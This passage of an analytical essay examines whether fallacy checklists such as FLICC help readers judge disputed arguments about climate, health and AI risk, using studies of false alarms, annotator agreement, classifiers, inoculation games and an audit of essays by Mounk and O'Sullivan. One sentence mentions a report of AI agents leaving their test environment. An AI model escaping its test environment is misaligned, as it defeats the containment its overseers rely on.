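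Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare and that the fear of them is misplaced. Their sample cannot show how rare they are, because it contains only warnings that critics had called false alarms, and nobody knows how many other warnings there were. The sample is more useful for judging the critics. Hansen and Tickner judged that at least 28 of the 88 accusations were wrong, including those about acid rain, the ozone layer and global warming, so an outsider should not take such an accusation as good evidence that a warning is false.

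The review also casts doubt on Mazur's count. Hansen and Tickner cite him on several of their 88 cases and accept one, the feared return of a maize disease, as a false positive. But they classify two others, mercury in fish and the flavouring monosodium glutamate, as real risks. They leave the cranberry scare undecided, whereas Resources calls it false. If two of Mazur's 13 false warnings were actually true, the invented ratio of 2.9 would become 2.2 if both came from officials or advocates, and 7.7 if both came from scientists. With so few cases, reclassifying two can change the ratio by more than the difference between a weak mark and a fairly good one.

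A warning can also be sound and still turn out to be wrong. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of influenza that resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and one of them died. Several theories about how influenza returns pointed to a pandemic, and new strains had always caused one before. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had the injection, which led to some deaths, and the epidemic never came. Hansen and Tickner think that, even with hindsight, the decision was not obviously an overreaction. A study that judged people by what happened would class these officials as alarmists.

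### Whether readers see the same marks

A mark is of little use if two readers of the same text disagree about whether it is there. Researchers who train computers to detect fallacies first need people to label the texts, so they have measured how well the labelers agree. They usually report a score such as Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

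A kappa of 0.5 is lower than it may sound. Suppose two readers each find cherry-picking in 20 of 100 texts. They would agree on 68 by chance, mostly because both would find nothing. If they actually agree on 84, the kappa is (84 − 68)/(100 − 68), or 0.5. Both readers then find cherry-picking in only 12 of the same texts, and each finds it in eight where the other does not.

Agreement scores between readers are typically near 0.5. *MAFALDA* (2023) lists earlier results of 0.46 to 0.60 for one set of fallacies and 0.515 for another. Agreement was much better, at 0.79, when readers looked only for personal attacks. In *Missci* (2024), a study of arguments that misrepresent scientific papers, the score was 0.52, and each reader found on average 72.5% of the fallacious steps that the group found. In *Flee the Flaw* (2024), the score was 0.54 when readers identified the underlying structure of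 a fallacy.

Careless reading explains only part of the disagreement over labels, because many fallacies overlap. *CoCoLoFa* (2024) reports that even when writers had deliberately put a particular fallacy into a comment, readers sometimes saw a different one. *MAFALDA* allows several labels to be equally valid for one passage. For *Fine-grained Fallacy Detection with Human Label Variation* (2025), two experts worked with a list of 20 fallacies, and their labels moved closer together over several rounds of discussion. An outsider reading the news has no partner with whom to discuss the labels.

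People agree better about what a text claims than about how it argues. In *ClimateCheck 2026* (2026), readers sorted texts by the climate narrative they contained, such as that the warming is natural, and agreement between pairs of readers scored 0.75 to 0.82. There were exceptions, including one rare label that readers applied 12 times without any two of them applying it to the same text. *Enhancing LLMs for Governance with Human Oversight* (2025) reports an agreement score of 0.89 between a language model and experts who sorted false or misleading climate claims by content. The gap is large, though the scores are only roughly comparable because these studies used different texts and measures.

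Such disagreement makes even a good mark less useful. Suppose that 60% of unsound texts and 20% of sound ones contain cherry-picking, so that it is three times as common in unsound texts. A reader who notices it in 72.5% of the texts that contain it, and wrongly reports it in 20% of those that lack it, will report it in 51.5% of unsound texts and 30.5% of sound ones, which is only about 1.7 times as often.

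### A classifier trained on FLICC

Computers at least apply labels consistently. In *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation*, Zanartu, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 2,509 examples of climate misinformation and labelled each with one of 12 fallacies from Cook's longer version of FLICC. They trained a language model on most of the examples and tested it on 256 it had not seen. It labelled 74% of these correctly. Always guessing the most common label would have scored 14%, and GPT-4, a general model OpenAI has long since replaced, scored 32%.

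They report a separate F1 score for each fallacy, which is high only if the model finds most of the examples and raises few false alarms:

| Fallacy | F1 score | Texts in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Fake experts | 1.00 | 7 |
| Conspiracy theory | 0.80 | 22 |
| Cherry-picking | 0.77 | 31 |
| Impossible expectations | 0.77 | 21 |
| Slothful induction (ignoring relevant evidence) | 0.53 | 25 |
| False equivalence | 0.43 | 8 |

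The perfect score for fake experts is based on seven texts. Zanartu and colleagues attribute the poor result for slothful induction partly to its overlap with cherry-picking, since both involve ignoring evidence. GPT-4 identified only one of the 21 examples of impossible expectations, and it labelled 84 texts "oversimplification" when only 20 texts belonged in that category.

These results do not show that the marks distinguish bad arguments from sound ones, because every text in the collection was misinformation. The model had to decide which fallacy each text contained, and "none" was not an option. It would therefore have assigned a fallacy to a sound paragraph too. GPT-4 nevertheless answered "none" for four texts, and the scoring counted these answers as mistakes. To measure specificity, the researchers would also have needed sound texts about the climate.

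The labels are open to argument. Zanartu and colleagues define impossible expectations as demanding unrealistic certainty before acting, but their example is a claim that a 40% cut in American emissions would have no measurable effect on the rise in carbon dioxide. That claim is about how little one policy would achieve, not about certainty. It may be false about emissions, but it is a reasonable kind of point to make. A risk sceptic might similarly say that a pause in AI training would achieve little if only one country observed it, and might well be right.

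### Better judgement or more suspicion

Psychologists have also tested the effects of teaching people to recognise misleading techniques. They call this inoculation, because a small dose of manipulation is supposed to protect people against larger ones. In the online game *Bad News*, for example, players pose as producers of fake news and practise techniques such as spreading conspiracy theories and discrediting critics. Early studies found that players rated false news as less reliable after playing.

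That could happen because players had become better judges, or because they had become more suspicious of everything. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for radar operators, separates these two effects. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, explains that it describes a decision-maker by discrimination, the ability to tell good from bad, and by bias, the tendency to favour one answer. A common measure of discrimination is

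d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of false items that a person calls false, F is the share of true items that he wrongly calls false, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve.

Suppose that before the game a player labels as false 60% of false stories and 30% of true ones. After the game, he labels as false 75% of false stories and 45% of true ones. He catches more false stories, but d′ has barely changed, from 0.78 to 0.80. The likelihood ratio for a "false" label has fallen from 2 to 1.7, so the label is now weaker evidence that a story is false.

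Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, reanalysed five studies of such games using the ROC curve, which plots H against F at every level of suspicion. The area under the curve is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for a perfect judge. When the studies had used comparable true and false stories, they found that *Bad News* and a similar game, *Go Viral!*, did not improve discrimination. Players called more stories false, including true ones. Four teams later repeated one of the original experiments with more true tweets, and playing *Bad News* lowered belief in true and false tweets by about the same amount.

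Part of the dispute is about measurement. Many researchers had subtracted the average rating of false items from the average rating of true ones. Higham and his co-authors show that this difference can grow merely because people shift their standards. Altay and Pfänder make a similar complaint about misinformation research more widely.

The largest reply also uses signal detection. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. According to Stafford, they found no general rise in suspicion. Although one of the researchers, Sander van der Linden, helped to develop *Bad News*, the analysis is the strongest evidence that inoculation works because it is large and uses the critics'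 own method. The critics' result may hold for particular games and sets of stories. *Inoculation Theory As A Design Approach To Game-Based Misinformation Interventions*, which cites the new analysis, still treats the question as disputed.

Even a clear improvement would not show that the marks reveal who is right. In many inoculation experiments, researchers write or choose misleading items that contain the techniques, and choose reliable items that do not, so the marks separate the two by design. Participants who learn to spot the marks will score better, but their scores do not measure how often honest people use the same techniques outside the laboratory.

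Some of the benefit may also come from getting feedback during practice. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues found in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* that players became better at telling misinformation from reliable content if the games included exercises with feedback. Giving feedback requires knowing which items are false. A trainer could know this for claims about what AI systems did last month, but nobody could know it for claims about extinction.

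### From chemicals and climate to AI

Mazur studied health warnings, Zanartu and colleagues studied climate myths, and the inoculation researchers mostly studied news. None of their figures measures how well a mark works on arguments about AI risk, and some of the marks are hard to apply to those arguments at all.

Mazur's rule about sources depends on a distinction that is unclear in the AI dispute. In AISI's report on agents that left their test environment, researchers described what they had measured, and warnings of that kind usually proved true in his sample. But AISI is part of the British government, and warnings from officials proved true much less often. Hinton is an eminent scientist, but his estimate of the chance of extinction is a personal judgement, not the result of a study. Mazur's rule that isolated warnings are more reliable counts against every current warning about AI,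 true or false, because the news is full of them.

His finding about hype probably transfers better, because it requires no judgement about institutions. Companies, campaigners and journalists have strong reasons to publicise a warning about AI whether or not it is true, so the effort they put into publicising it gives an outsider little reason to believe it more or less.

The climate classifier has a more basic problem. Its makers could label a text as misinformation because climate scientists had already settled the claims in it. Anyone building the same tool for AI would have to decide which claims about catastrophe are false before training it, and the tool would then repeat those decisions.

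Researchers could run a fair test on AI claims whose outcomes are now known, such as predictions that a system would or would not reach a certain standard by a certain date. They would collect arguments published before the result, remove the names, and ask readers who did not know the outcome to look for each mark. They would need about 80 wrong arguments and 80 right ones to distinguish a mark that appears in 40% of the wrong arguments and 20% of the right ones from a mark that is equally common in both. Collecting that many is feasible for predictions about what AI can do, but not for predictions of catastrophe. A mark that helped identify poor forecasts about mathematics contests might not help with forecasts about extinction.

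## Whether the checklists follow the side of their user

Nobody has run such a test on arguments about AI, so a reader who finds a mark has only his own judgement to rely on. Critics of the lists suspect that his judgement follows his side. None of them makes the whole case alone, but together their points form an argument in four steps:

1. The marks are too loosely defined for anyone to apply them mechanically.
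2. To apply them, a reader therefore needs a view of the first-order evidence.
3. That view tends to follow the reader's side.
4. So the verdict mostly repeats what the reader believed at the start.

The argument that checklists follow the side of their user succeeds to the extent that someone who knew only a reader's opinion could have predicted his verdict. A reader who starts with a correct opinion will still usually reach a correct verdict, but he will have learned nothing from the checklist.

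### The fallacy fork

The best case for the first step is the "Fallacy Fork", a dilemma that the philosophers Boudry, Paglieri and Pigliucci describe in *The Fake, the Flimsy, and the Fallacious* (2015). Anyone who defines a fallacy has to choose between a strict definition and a loose one. Under a strict definition, an argument is a fallacy only if the speaker claims that the conclusion follows for certain, or nearly so. Such arguments are plainly bad, but hardly anyone makes them outside textbooks. Under a loose definition, the speaker need only claim that the premise makes the conclusion more plausible. Arguments of this kind are common, and many are good.

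One of their examples is the fallacy of inferring that one event caused another because it came first. A man takes a homeopathic pill for a cold, feels better three days later and credits the pill. Another man eats a mushroom, feels sick a few hours later and blames the mushroom. Both arguments have the same form, but the second is sensible. Mushrooms can contain poisons that cause nausea, whereas a homeopathic pill contains nothing that could cure a cold, and colds go away on their own.

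Arguments from missing evidence work the same way. Sceptics cite the lack of remains as a reason to doubt that secret satanic cults sacrificed babies, and creationists cite gaps in the fossil record as a reason to doubt evolution. Suppose there were a 1% chance of finding no remains if the cults had existed, and a 95% chance that a particular fossil would be missing if evolution were true. The missing remains would then count against the cults by 100 to 1, while the missing fossil would count against evolution by only about 1.05 to 1. These percentages are invented, but realistic ones would have to come from knowledge of crime and fossils, not from the name of the fallacy.

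Boudry has since restated the argument for general readers in *The Fallacy Fallacy*, published by Persuasion. In a passage reprinted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), he discusses professors who tell students to hunt for fallacies. Boudry tried the exercise himself and mostly came away "empty-handed". He writes that a student who finds nothing will complete the assignment by using a looser standard for what counts as a fallacy.

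Other items in FLICC are also hard to apply, whether they are defined strictly or loosely. A strict definition of "fake expert" leaves out trained dissenters such as Richard Lindzen, and a loose one would have included Alfred Wegener for decades. Readers can seldom prove cherry-picking if it means knowingly hiding evidence, and almost every essay does it if it means leaving out something important.

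Both sides can also use loose definitions. Boudry and colleagues point out that the creationist Phillip Johnson used the astronomer Carl Sagan's "baloney detection kit", a popular list of fallacies, against evolutionary biologists. People who deny climate change accuse scientists of assuming that one event caused another just because it came first, and dismiss expert panels as appeals to popularity.

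Defenders of fallacy lists object that strict cases of fallacies are more common than Boudry thinks. According to Boudry, the physician and sceptic Steven Novella told him he needed to "get out more" and spend time "in the trenches" with active sceptics. The AI dispute supports Novella somewhat. Yampolskiy repeats the remark that machines have never killed millions of people and therefore never will, which is very close to a textbook fallacy.

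John Cook's reply is a method for checking claims that does not require expertise in climate science, which he published in 2018 with two philosophers, Peter Ellerton and David Kinkead. The user writes out a claim's premises and conclusion, checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, looks for hidden premises and ambiguous words, and checks whether the premises are true. Cook, Ellerton and Kinkead applied the method to 42 common claims by people who reject climate science and found fallacious reasoning in all 42.

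That result is less impressive than it sounds, because rewriting a casual remark as a strict argument can introduce the flaw. "The climate has changed naturally before" doesn't prove that the present change is natural, but a speaker may only mean that natural causes should be investigated. Climate scientists have investigated them and ruled them out as the main cause, and readers need to know that before they can call the remark a bad reason for doubt today. Cook and his co-authors also did not report how often the method labels sound arguments as fallacious.

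The first step is therefore right about most marks but not all. Readers agree fairly well about personal attacks and can often tell from the wording alone whether a writer claims certainty.

### Using a mark without knowing the subject

In *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018), de Melo-Martín and Intemann examine three tests for illegitimate dissent: whether the dissenter acts in bad faith, breaks the rules of science, or imposes unfair risks on others. They conclude that none is reliable. Motives are hard to establish, and a critic with bad motives may still have found a real error. Scientists who disagree about a subject often also disagree about which rules apply and whether a critic has answered an objection. An outsider can't judge the answer without the expert knowledge that he hoped not to need. De Melo-Martín and Intemann recommend that scientists spend less effort on identifying bad dissenters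 and more on earning trust and discussing the values behind policies.

West makes the same complaint more bluntly in *The Denialism Frame*. He argues that a reader needs deep and unbiased knowledge of the subject to recognise a cherry-picked paper or a false expert. But a reader with that knowledge would already know which side was right, which is what the checklist was supposed to help them find out. West calls this a "fatal recursion". He adds that an accusation of cherry-picking can itself be cherry-picked, if the accuser presents only the worst part of the other side's case.

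The essay appeared on Judith Curry's blog, which is popular with people who doubt mainstream climate science. They had an interest in discrediting a list that critics used against them. Even so, an early commenter unintentionally supported West's argument by writing that the term "false experts" made him think of Al Gore.

West's argument has two weaknesses. He says that conspiracy theories and fallacies often abound on both sides of a long dispute, but he does not count them, and a mark found on both sides can still be three times as common on one. He also concedes that the evidence that HIV causes AIDS is definitive, and that evolution looks like a very safe bet. A reader can know this without specialist training, so the recursion can be overcome for settled questions. West's stronger example is evolution ten years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, when even educated people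 could not tell what would count as proof.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson defends the idea of science denial in a way that accepts the second step. In a 2017 paper he compared people who deny relativity, evolution and climate change, and found that they share several habits, including inventing controversies and applying special standards of proof. He treats science denial as a form of pseudoscience, which by his definition must involve a claim that is seriously unreliable as judged by the best available science. On this account, scientists first establish that a claim is wrong, and the list then describes how its defenders behave. The account is coherent, but it means that an outsider can't use the list to discover who is right. It also offers little help with AI extinction, where there is no consensus to deny.

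### Kahan's experiment on experts

The third step is a claim about psychology, and the best-known evidence for it comes from an experiment on whom people regard as experts. Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, studied 1,500 American adults. They first measured each person's values, on a range from favouring hierarchy and individual freedom from interference to favouring equality and collective action.

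Participants then imagined that a friend wanted to read a book about a disputed subject and had asked them whether its author was a knowledgeable and trustworthy expert. The subjects were climate change, nuclear waste and carrying concealed handguns. Participants saw the author's photograph and his credentials, which included a doctorate from one elite university, a post at another and membership of the National Academy of Sciences. Half read an excerpt in which the author called the risk high, and half read one in which he called it low.

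The author had the same credentials in both versions, but whether participants accepted him as an expert depended on his position and their values. When he wrote that climate change was an established risk, people with individualistic values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian values to accept him as an expert. When he wrote that the evidence was unsettled, the egalitarians were over 50 points less likely to accept him. The gaps were also large for handguns but smaller for nuclear waste. In a survey, the two groups also disagreed about what most scientists believed.

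Unbiased people would also disagree to some extent about whether the author is an expert. Suppose that a real expert is right 90% of the time and an impostor half the time, and that two readers each give the author an 80% chance of being a real expert. The author then says that the climate risk is low. A reader who had put the chance of a high risk at 90% should now give the author only a 59% chance of being a real expert, while a reader who had put it at 10% should raise the author's chance to 87%. Neither has made a mistake, and a difference of that size could change many people's answers about whether the author is an expert. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the gap was bias.

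But the fourth step can happen without bias. If the first reader treats his low opinion of the author as fresh evidence that the risk is high, he counts his belief in the risk twice, because that belief produced the low opinion. A reader who uses the fake-experts mark this way will become more confident each time he meets an opponent, without learning anything about the climate.

### Attempts to repeat and to refute it

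The argument over whether such results replicate has mostly concerned Kahan's related work. In one experiment, he and his colleagues found that people who are good with numbers misread data on gun control in the direction of their politics more than people who are bad with numbers did. In 2017, the psychologists Ballarini and Sloman reported that they had failed to replicate this "motivated numeracy effect". Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, replied that Ballarini and Sloman's study had too few participants to detect the effect and that the group's own replication had succeeded. In emails published in *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan complained that the two studies also differed in how widely participants varied in politics and skill with numbers, and the other team acknowledged the difference. None of this directly tests whether the experiment on experts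 replicates.

A second dispute bears more closely on the third step. If people filter experts through their values, telling them that scientists agree should change few minds. In 2015 Sander van der Linden and colleagues reported that such messages raised Americans' belief in climate change. Kahan reanalysed their data in *The “Gateway Belief” illusion* and disputed what the study showed. He also cited a partial replication by Dixon, Hmielowski and Ma, in which the messages did not affect beliefs. In 2024 Bojana Većkalov and colleagues published a test of such messages on more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. People who learned how far scientists agree estimated the agreement more accurately and became slightly more likely to believe in climate change and worry about it, but they did not become more supportive of public action. People's values therefore do not block such information completely,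 which is why the third step needs the word "tends".

Cook and the psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky have evidence that teaching people about a mark of denialism can reduce the influence of their politics on how they respond to misinformation. In a 2017 experiment with Ullrich Ecker, they showed Americans misinformation about how much climate scientists agree. Supporters of free markets became less convinced that humans cause warming, while people who gave free markets little support became more convinced. The misinformation did not have these effects when participants had first read an explanation of the fake-expert technique, illustrated with an old cigarette advertisement that cited thousands of physicians.

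The experiment shows that the lesson can work on people of different politics, but the researchers chose a misleading text for them to practise on. A teacher who disliked warnings about AI could use the same cigarette advertisement to prepare students for an open letter signed by thousands of researchers. The experiment does not show whether the students would notice that many of the signatories, unlike the physicians in the advertisement, had studied the subject.

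Lewandowsky's better reply is a blind test. In 2016 he and three colleagues translated climate data, and common contrarian claims about the data, into economic terms and asked economists to judge the claims. The economists found them misleading. Their side in the climate dispute cannot have determined their verdict, because they had no reason to think of climate politics. But they were experts in reading that kind of data, unlike an outsider with a checklist.

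McKee and Diethelm, who helped to spread the list, admit in their *BMJ* article that researchers have the same weakness as other people. They write that reviewers find real or imagined flaws in papers whose message they dislike and overlook real errors in papers they agree with.

Nobody seems to have repeated Kahan's experiment with an AI researcher as the author. The results might be weaker, since views on AI do not yet divide neatly by party or by values. An experimenter would have to sort participants by what they already thought about AI, which would make it harder to tell bias from honest inference.

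### An audit of two essays

Two essays that accuse opposite sides of failing to face reality show how the marks work on real texts. One is an attack on "AI denialists" by Mounk, who founded Persuasion, the magazine that published Boudry's complaint about fallacy labels. Mounk describes three forms of denial in the press: that AI is incompetent, that it is only a "stochastic parrot" repeating patterns in human language, and that it will have little effect on the economy. The other is James O'Sullivan's *The Politics of Superintelligence*, which Noema published on 9 December 2025. O'Sullivan, a lecturer in English at University College Cork, argues that talk of superintelligence gives power to the companies that build AI and draws attention away from the people AI already harms.

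Mounk and O'Sullivan are only partly opposed. Mounk is answering people who doubt what AI can do, and he thinks AI could end scarcity or "even make obsolete the human race". O'Sullivan mainly criticises what warnings about AI are used for, and he says his argument does not depend on whether superintelligence arrives.

The scores below illustrate the method and are not a finding about either writer. They use the five FLICC marks plus certainty, one of the marks of alarmism. The scoring widens "conspiracy theories" to cover hidden motives and narrows "logical fallacies" to a single fallacy. The last column shows whether the score would change if the same sentence supported the other side.

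| Mark | Mounk | O'Sullivan | After swapping sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake experts | No: he says he is "not a computer programmer" | No: his case does not rest on authorities | Unchanged |
| Fallacy: assuming the disputed point | Yes: AI's importance is "as obvious as the significance of the Industrial Revolution should have been" | Yes: time spent on future AI is "a moment not spent addressing algorithmic harms" | Unchanged only if the scorer ignores whether the assumption is true |
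| Impossible expectations | Arguable: slow change in medicine tells us little about "the long-term potential of new technologies" | Arguable: early theorists offered "mathematical extrapolations rather than empirical observations" | Depends on the evidence |
| Cherry-picking | Yes: one essay, "not an altogether atypical" one, illustrates a large share of coverage | Yes: the "loudest prophets" build AI themselves, with no mention of Hinton or Bengio | Unchanged if the scorer knows both literatures |
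| Hidden motives | Yes: doubts are "little more than cope" | Yes: the change of subject is "neither accidental nor benign" | Unchanged |
| Certainty | Yes: people must "grapple with the inevitable" | No: "nothing about our technological future is inevitable" | Unchanged |

Arguments about motives are the easiest to swap between sides. O'Sullivan writes in Noema that the fundamental question is not whether artificial general intelligence is coming "but who benefits from making us believe it is". A lobbyist could ask who benefits from making us believe it isn't, and a scorer who objects to one question has to object to the other.

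O'Sullivan gives some evidence about interests. When OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, Microsoft, the company's main funder, offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him, and he returned to OpenAI. This shows that Microsoft had great influence, but not that Altman's warnings are insincere. Mounk gives no evidence that the people he criticises are comforting themselves. If the mark required a secret plan, as "conspiracy theory" normally does, Mounk's score would become "no" and O'Sullivan's "arguable".

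The comparison with the Industrial Revolution is harder to score. A commenter under Mounk's essay compared the AI boom to the Dutch tulip craze of the 1630s. Readers who expect AI to change everything will probably find the first comparison fair and the second silly, while readers who expect a crash will think the reverse. A consistent scorer would mark both, since each assumes an answer to the question in dispute.

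Someone worried about extinction could reverse O'Sullivan's claim about attention and complain that every moment spent on biased software is a moment not spent on survival. Both complaints assume that attention to one danger reduces attention to the other, which researchers can test. In 2025 Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published experiments with more than 10,000 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about it but did not make them less worried about immediate harms. This counts against the assumption as a claim about the public, but O'Sullivan also has governments and research funding in mind, which the experiments did not examine. A scorer who has not read such studies can see that O'Sullivan makes an assumption but cannot tell whether it is mistaken.

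The mark of impossible expectations works least well when the checklist is applied to the other side. Mounk attributes AI's small economic effect so far to slow institutions, especially in health care, but gives no date by which a small effect would count against his view. A risk proponent could explain the absence of a catastrophe so far in the same way. Whether either is making an excuse depends on how long a delay people should have expected. Mounk's explanation is plausible because factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, but a scorer has to know that history to recognize this.

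Mounk gets one more clear "yes" than O'Sullivan, but this does not make him less likely to be right. His claim that current AI systems can do far more than their detractors acknowledge is well supported, whatever he says about other people's motives. O'Sullivan's description of warehouse workers whose movements an algorithm directs does not depend on why Altman warns about extinction. Neither writer gets credit on the list for concessions, such as Mounk's that chatbots invent quotations and O'Sullivan's that early writers on superintelligence clarified real questions about control.

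### Two scorers who disagree

A second scorer would show how much the audit's results depend on the first scorer. In an invented example, Anna agrees with Mounk and Ben agrees with O'Sullivan. They divide each essay into 25 claims and decide separately whether each claim attributes a hidden motive to opponents without evidence.

| | Ben finds the mark | Ben does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna finds the mark | 8 | 9 | 17 |
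| Anna does not | 9 | 24 | 33 |
| Total | 17 | 33 | 50 |

They agree on 8 + 24 = 32 claims out of 50, so the observed agreement is 0.64. Each finds the mark in 17 of 50 claims, or 34%. By chance they would both find it in 0.34 × 0.34 of the claims and both not find it in 0.66 × 0.66, which makes the expected agreement 0.551. Cohen's kappa is therefore:

κ = (0.64 − 0.551) / (1 − 0.551) ≈ 0.20

That is poor, but kappa does not reveal why they disagree. Careless scorers who made random mistakes could produce exactly the same table. Splitting the 18 disagreements by essay separates the two explanations:

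- In Mounk's essay, Ben alone finds the mark eight times and Anna alone finds it once.
- In O'Sullivan's essay, Anna alone finds the mark eight times and Ben alone finds it once.

In 16 of the 18 disagreements, the extra mark falls on the essay that the scorer disagrees with. If the direction were random, a split at least this lopsided against the opposing essay would happen about once in 1,500 tries. Anna and Ben are following their sides rather than scoring carelessly, as the four-step argument predicts.

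High agreement between the two scorers would not have shown that the checklists were neutral if both scorers had been on the same side. Two supporters of Mounk might agree on 48 of the 50 claims because they share the same blind spots. Readers can therefore learn little from a published kappa on a disputed subject unless they also know what the scorers believed.

### A fairer list

The audit suggests four changes to how people use such lists. The first is to score single claims instead of whole essays or people. Mounk answers the "stochastic parrot" argument by pointing out that a machine that does weeks of skilled work in an instant will change the world however it works. That reply shows none of the six marks, but a total score for the essay hides this. Mounk also says that whether new jobs will replace lost ones is "at best an open question", so a scorer who labels him certain should say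 what he is certain about.

The checklist items also need neutral wording. The terms "conspiracy theory" and "denialist" imply a judgment before anyone has looked at the evidence. McKee and Diethelm complained in 2010 that people used "denier" too freely, and writers on AI now apply such words both to people who doubt that AI is dangerous and to those who doubt the AI boom.

When someone seems to be attacking an opponent's character, Boudry and colleagues suggest asking what else must be true for that trait to matter, instead of making an accusation. The speaker may then give a good reason, deny that he was implying anything, or show that he has no further argument. For the hidden-motives mark, the question could be "What evidence does the writer give for this motive?" The same question applies whether the writer accuses a company of spreading fear or a journalist of comforting himself.

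Scorers should come from both sides, work separately and publish their disagreements. Hiding the writer's name helps a little, although a reader can usually tell the writer's side within a paragraph of an essay on superintelligence. Lewandowsky's translation also disguises the subject. An organiser could rewrite O'Sullivan's claims about motive as claims about a drug company that warns of side effects, and ask the scorers whether the evidence supports them. The rewriting must preserve the strength of the evidence, so someone from each side should approve it.

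Finally, the scorers should write down beforehand what would count as an instance of each item. For cherry-picking, they could agree that an essay about who warns of superintelligence must mention prominent people who do not run AI companies. For impossible expectations, they could set a date after which a lack of productivity gains would count against a forecast of rapid change. If Anna and Ben could not agree on a date, they would have found a disagreement about AI itself, which neither could present as a flaw in the other side's reasoning.

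All this takes two opponents and several hours, which few newspaper readers have. A reader alone can still swap the sides by rewriting the sentence that annoyed him to support his own view, then asking whether he would still object. Because he judges his own answer, he will catch a double standard if he is willing to notice it, but not if he has a reason to excuse it.
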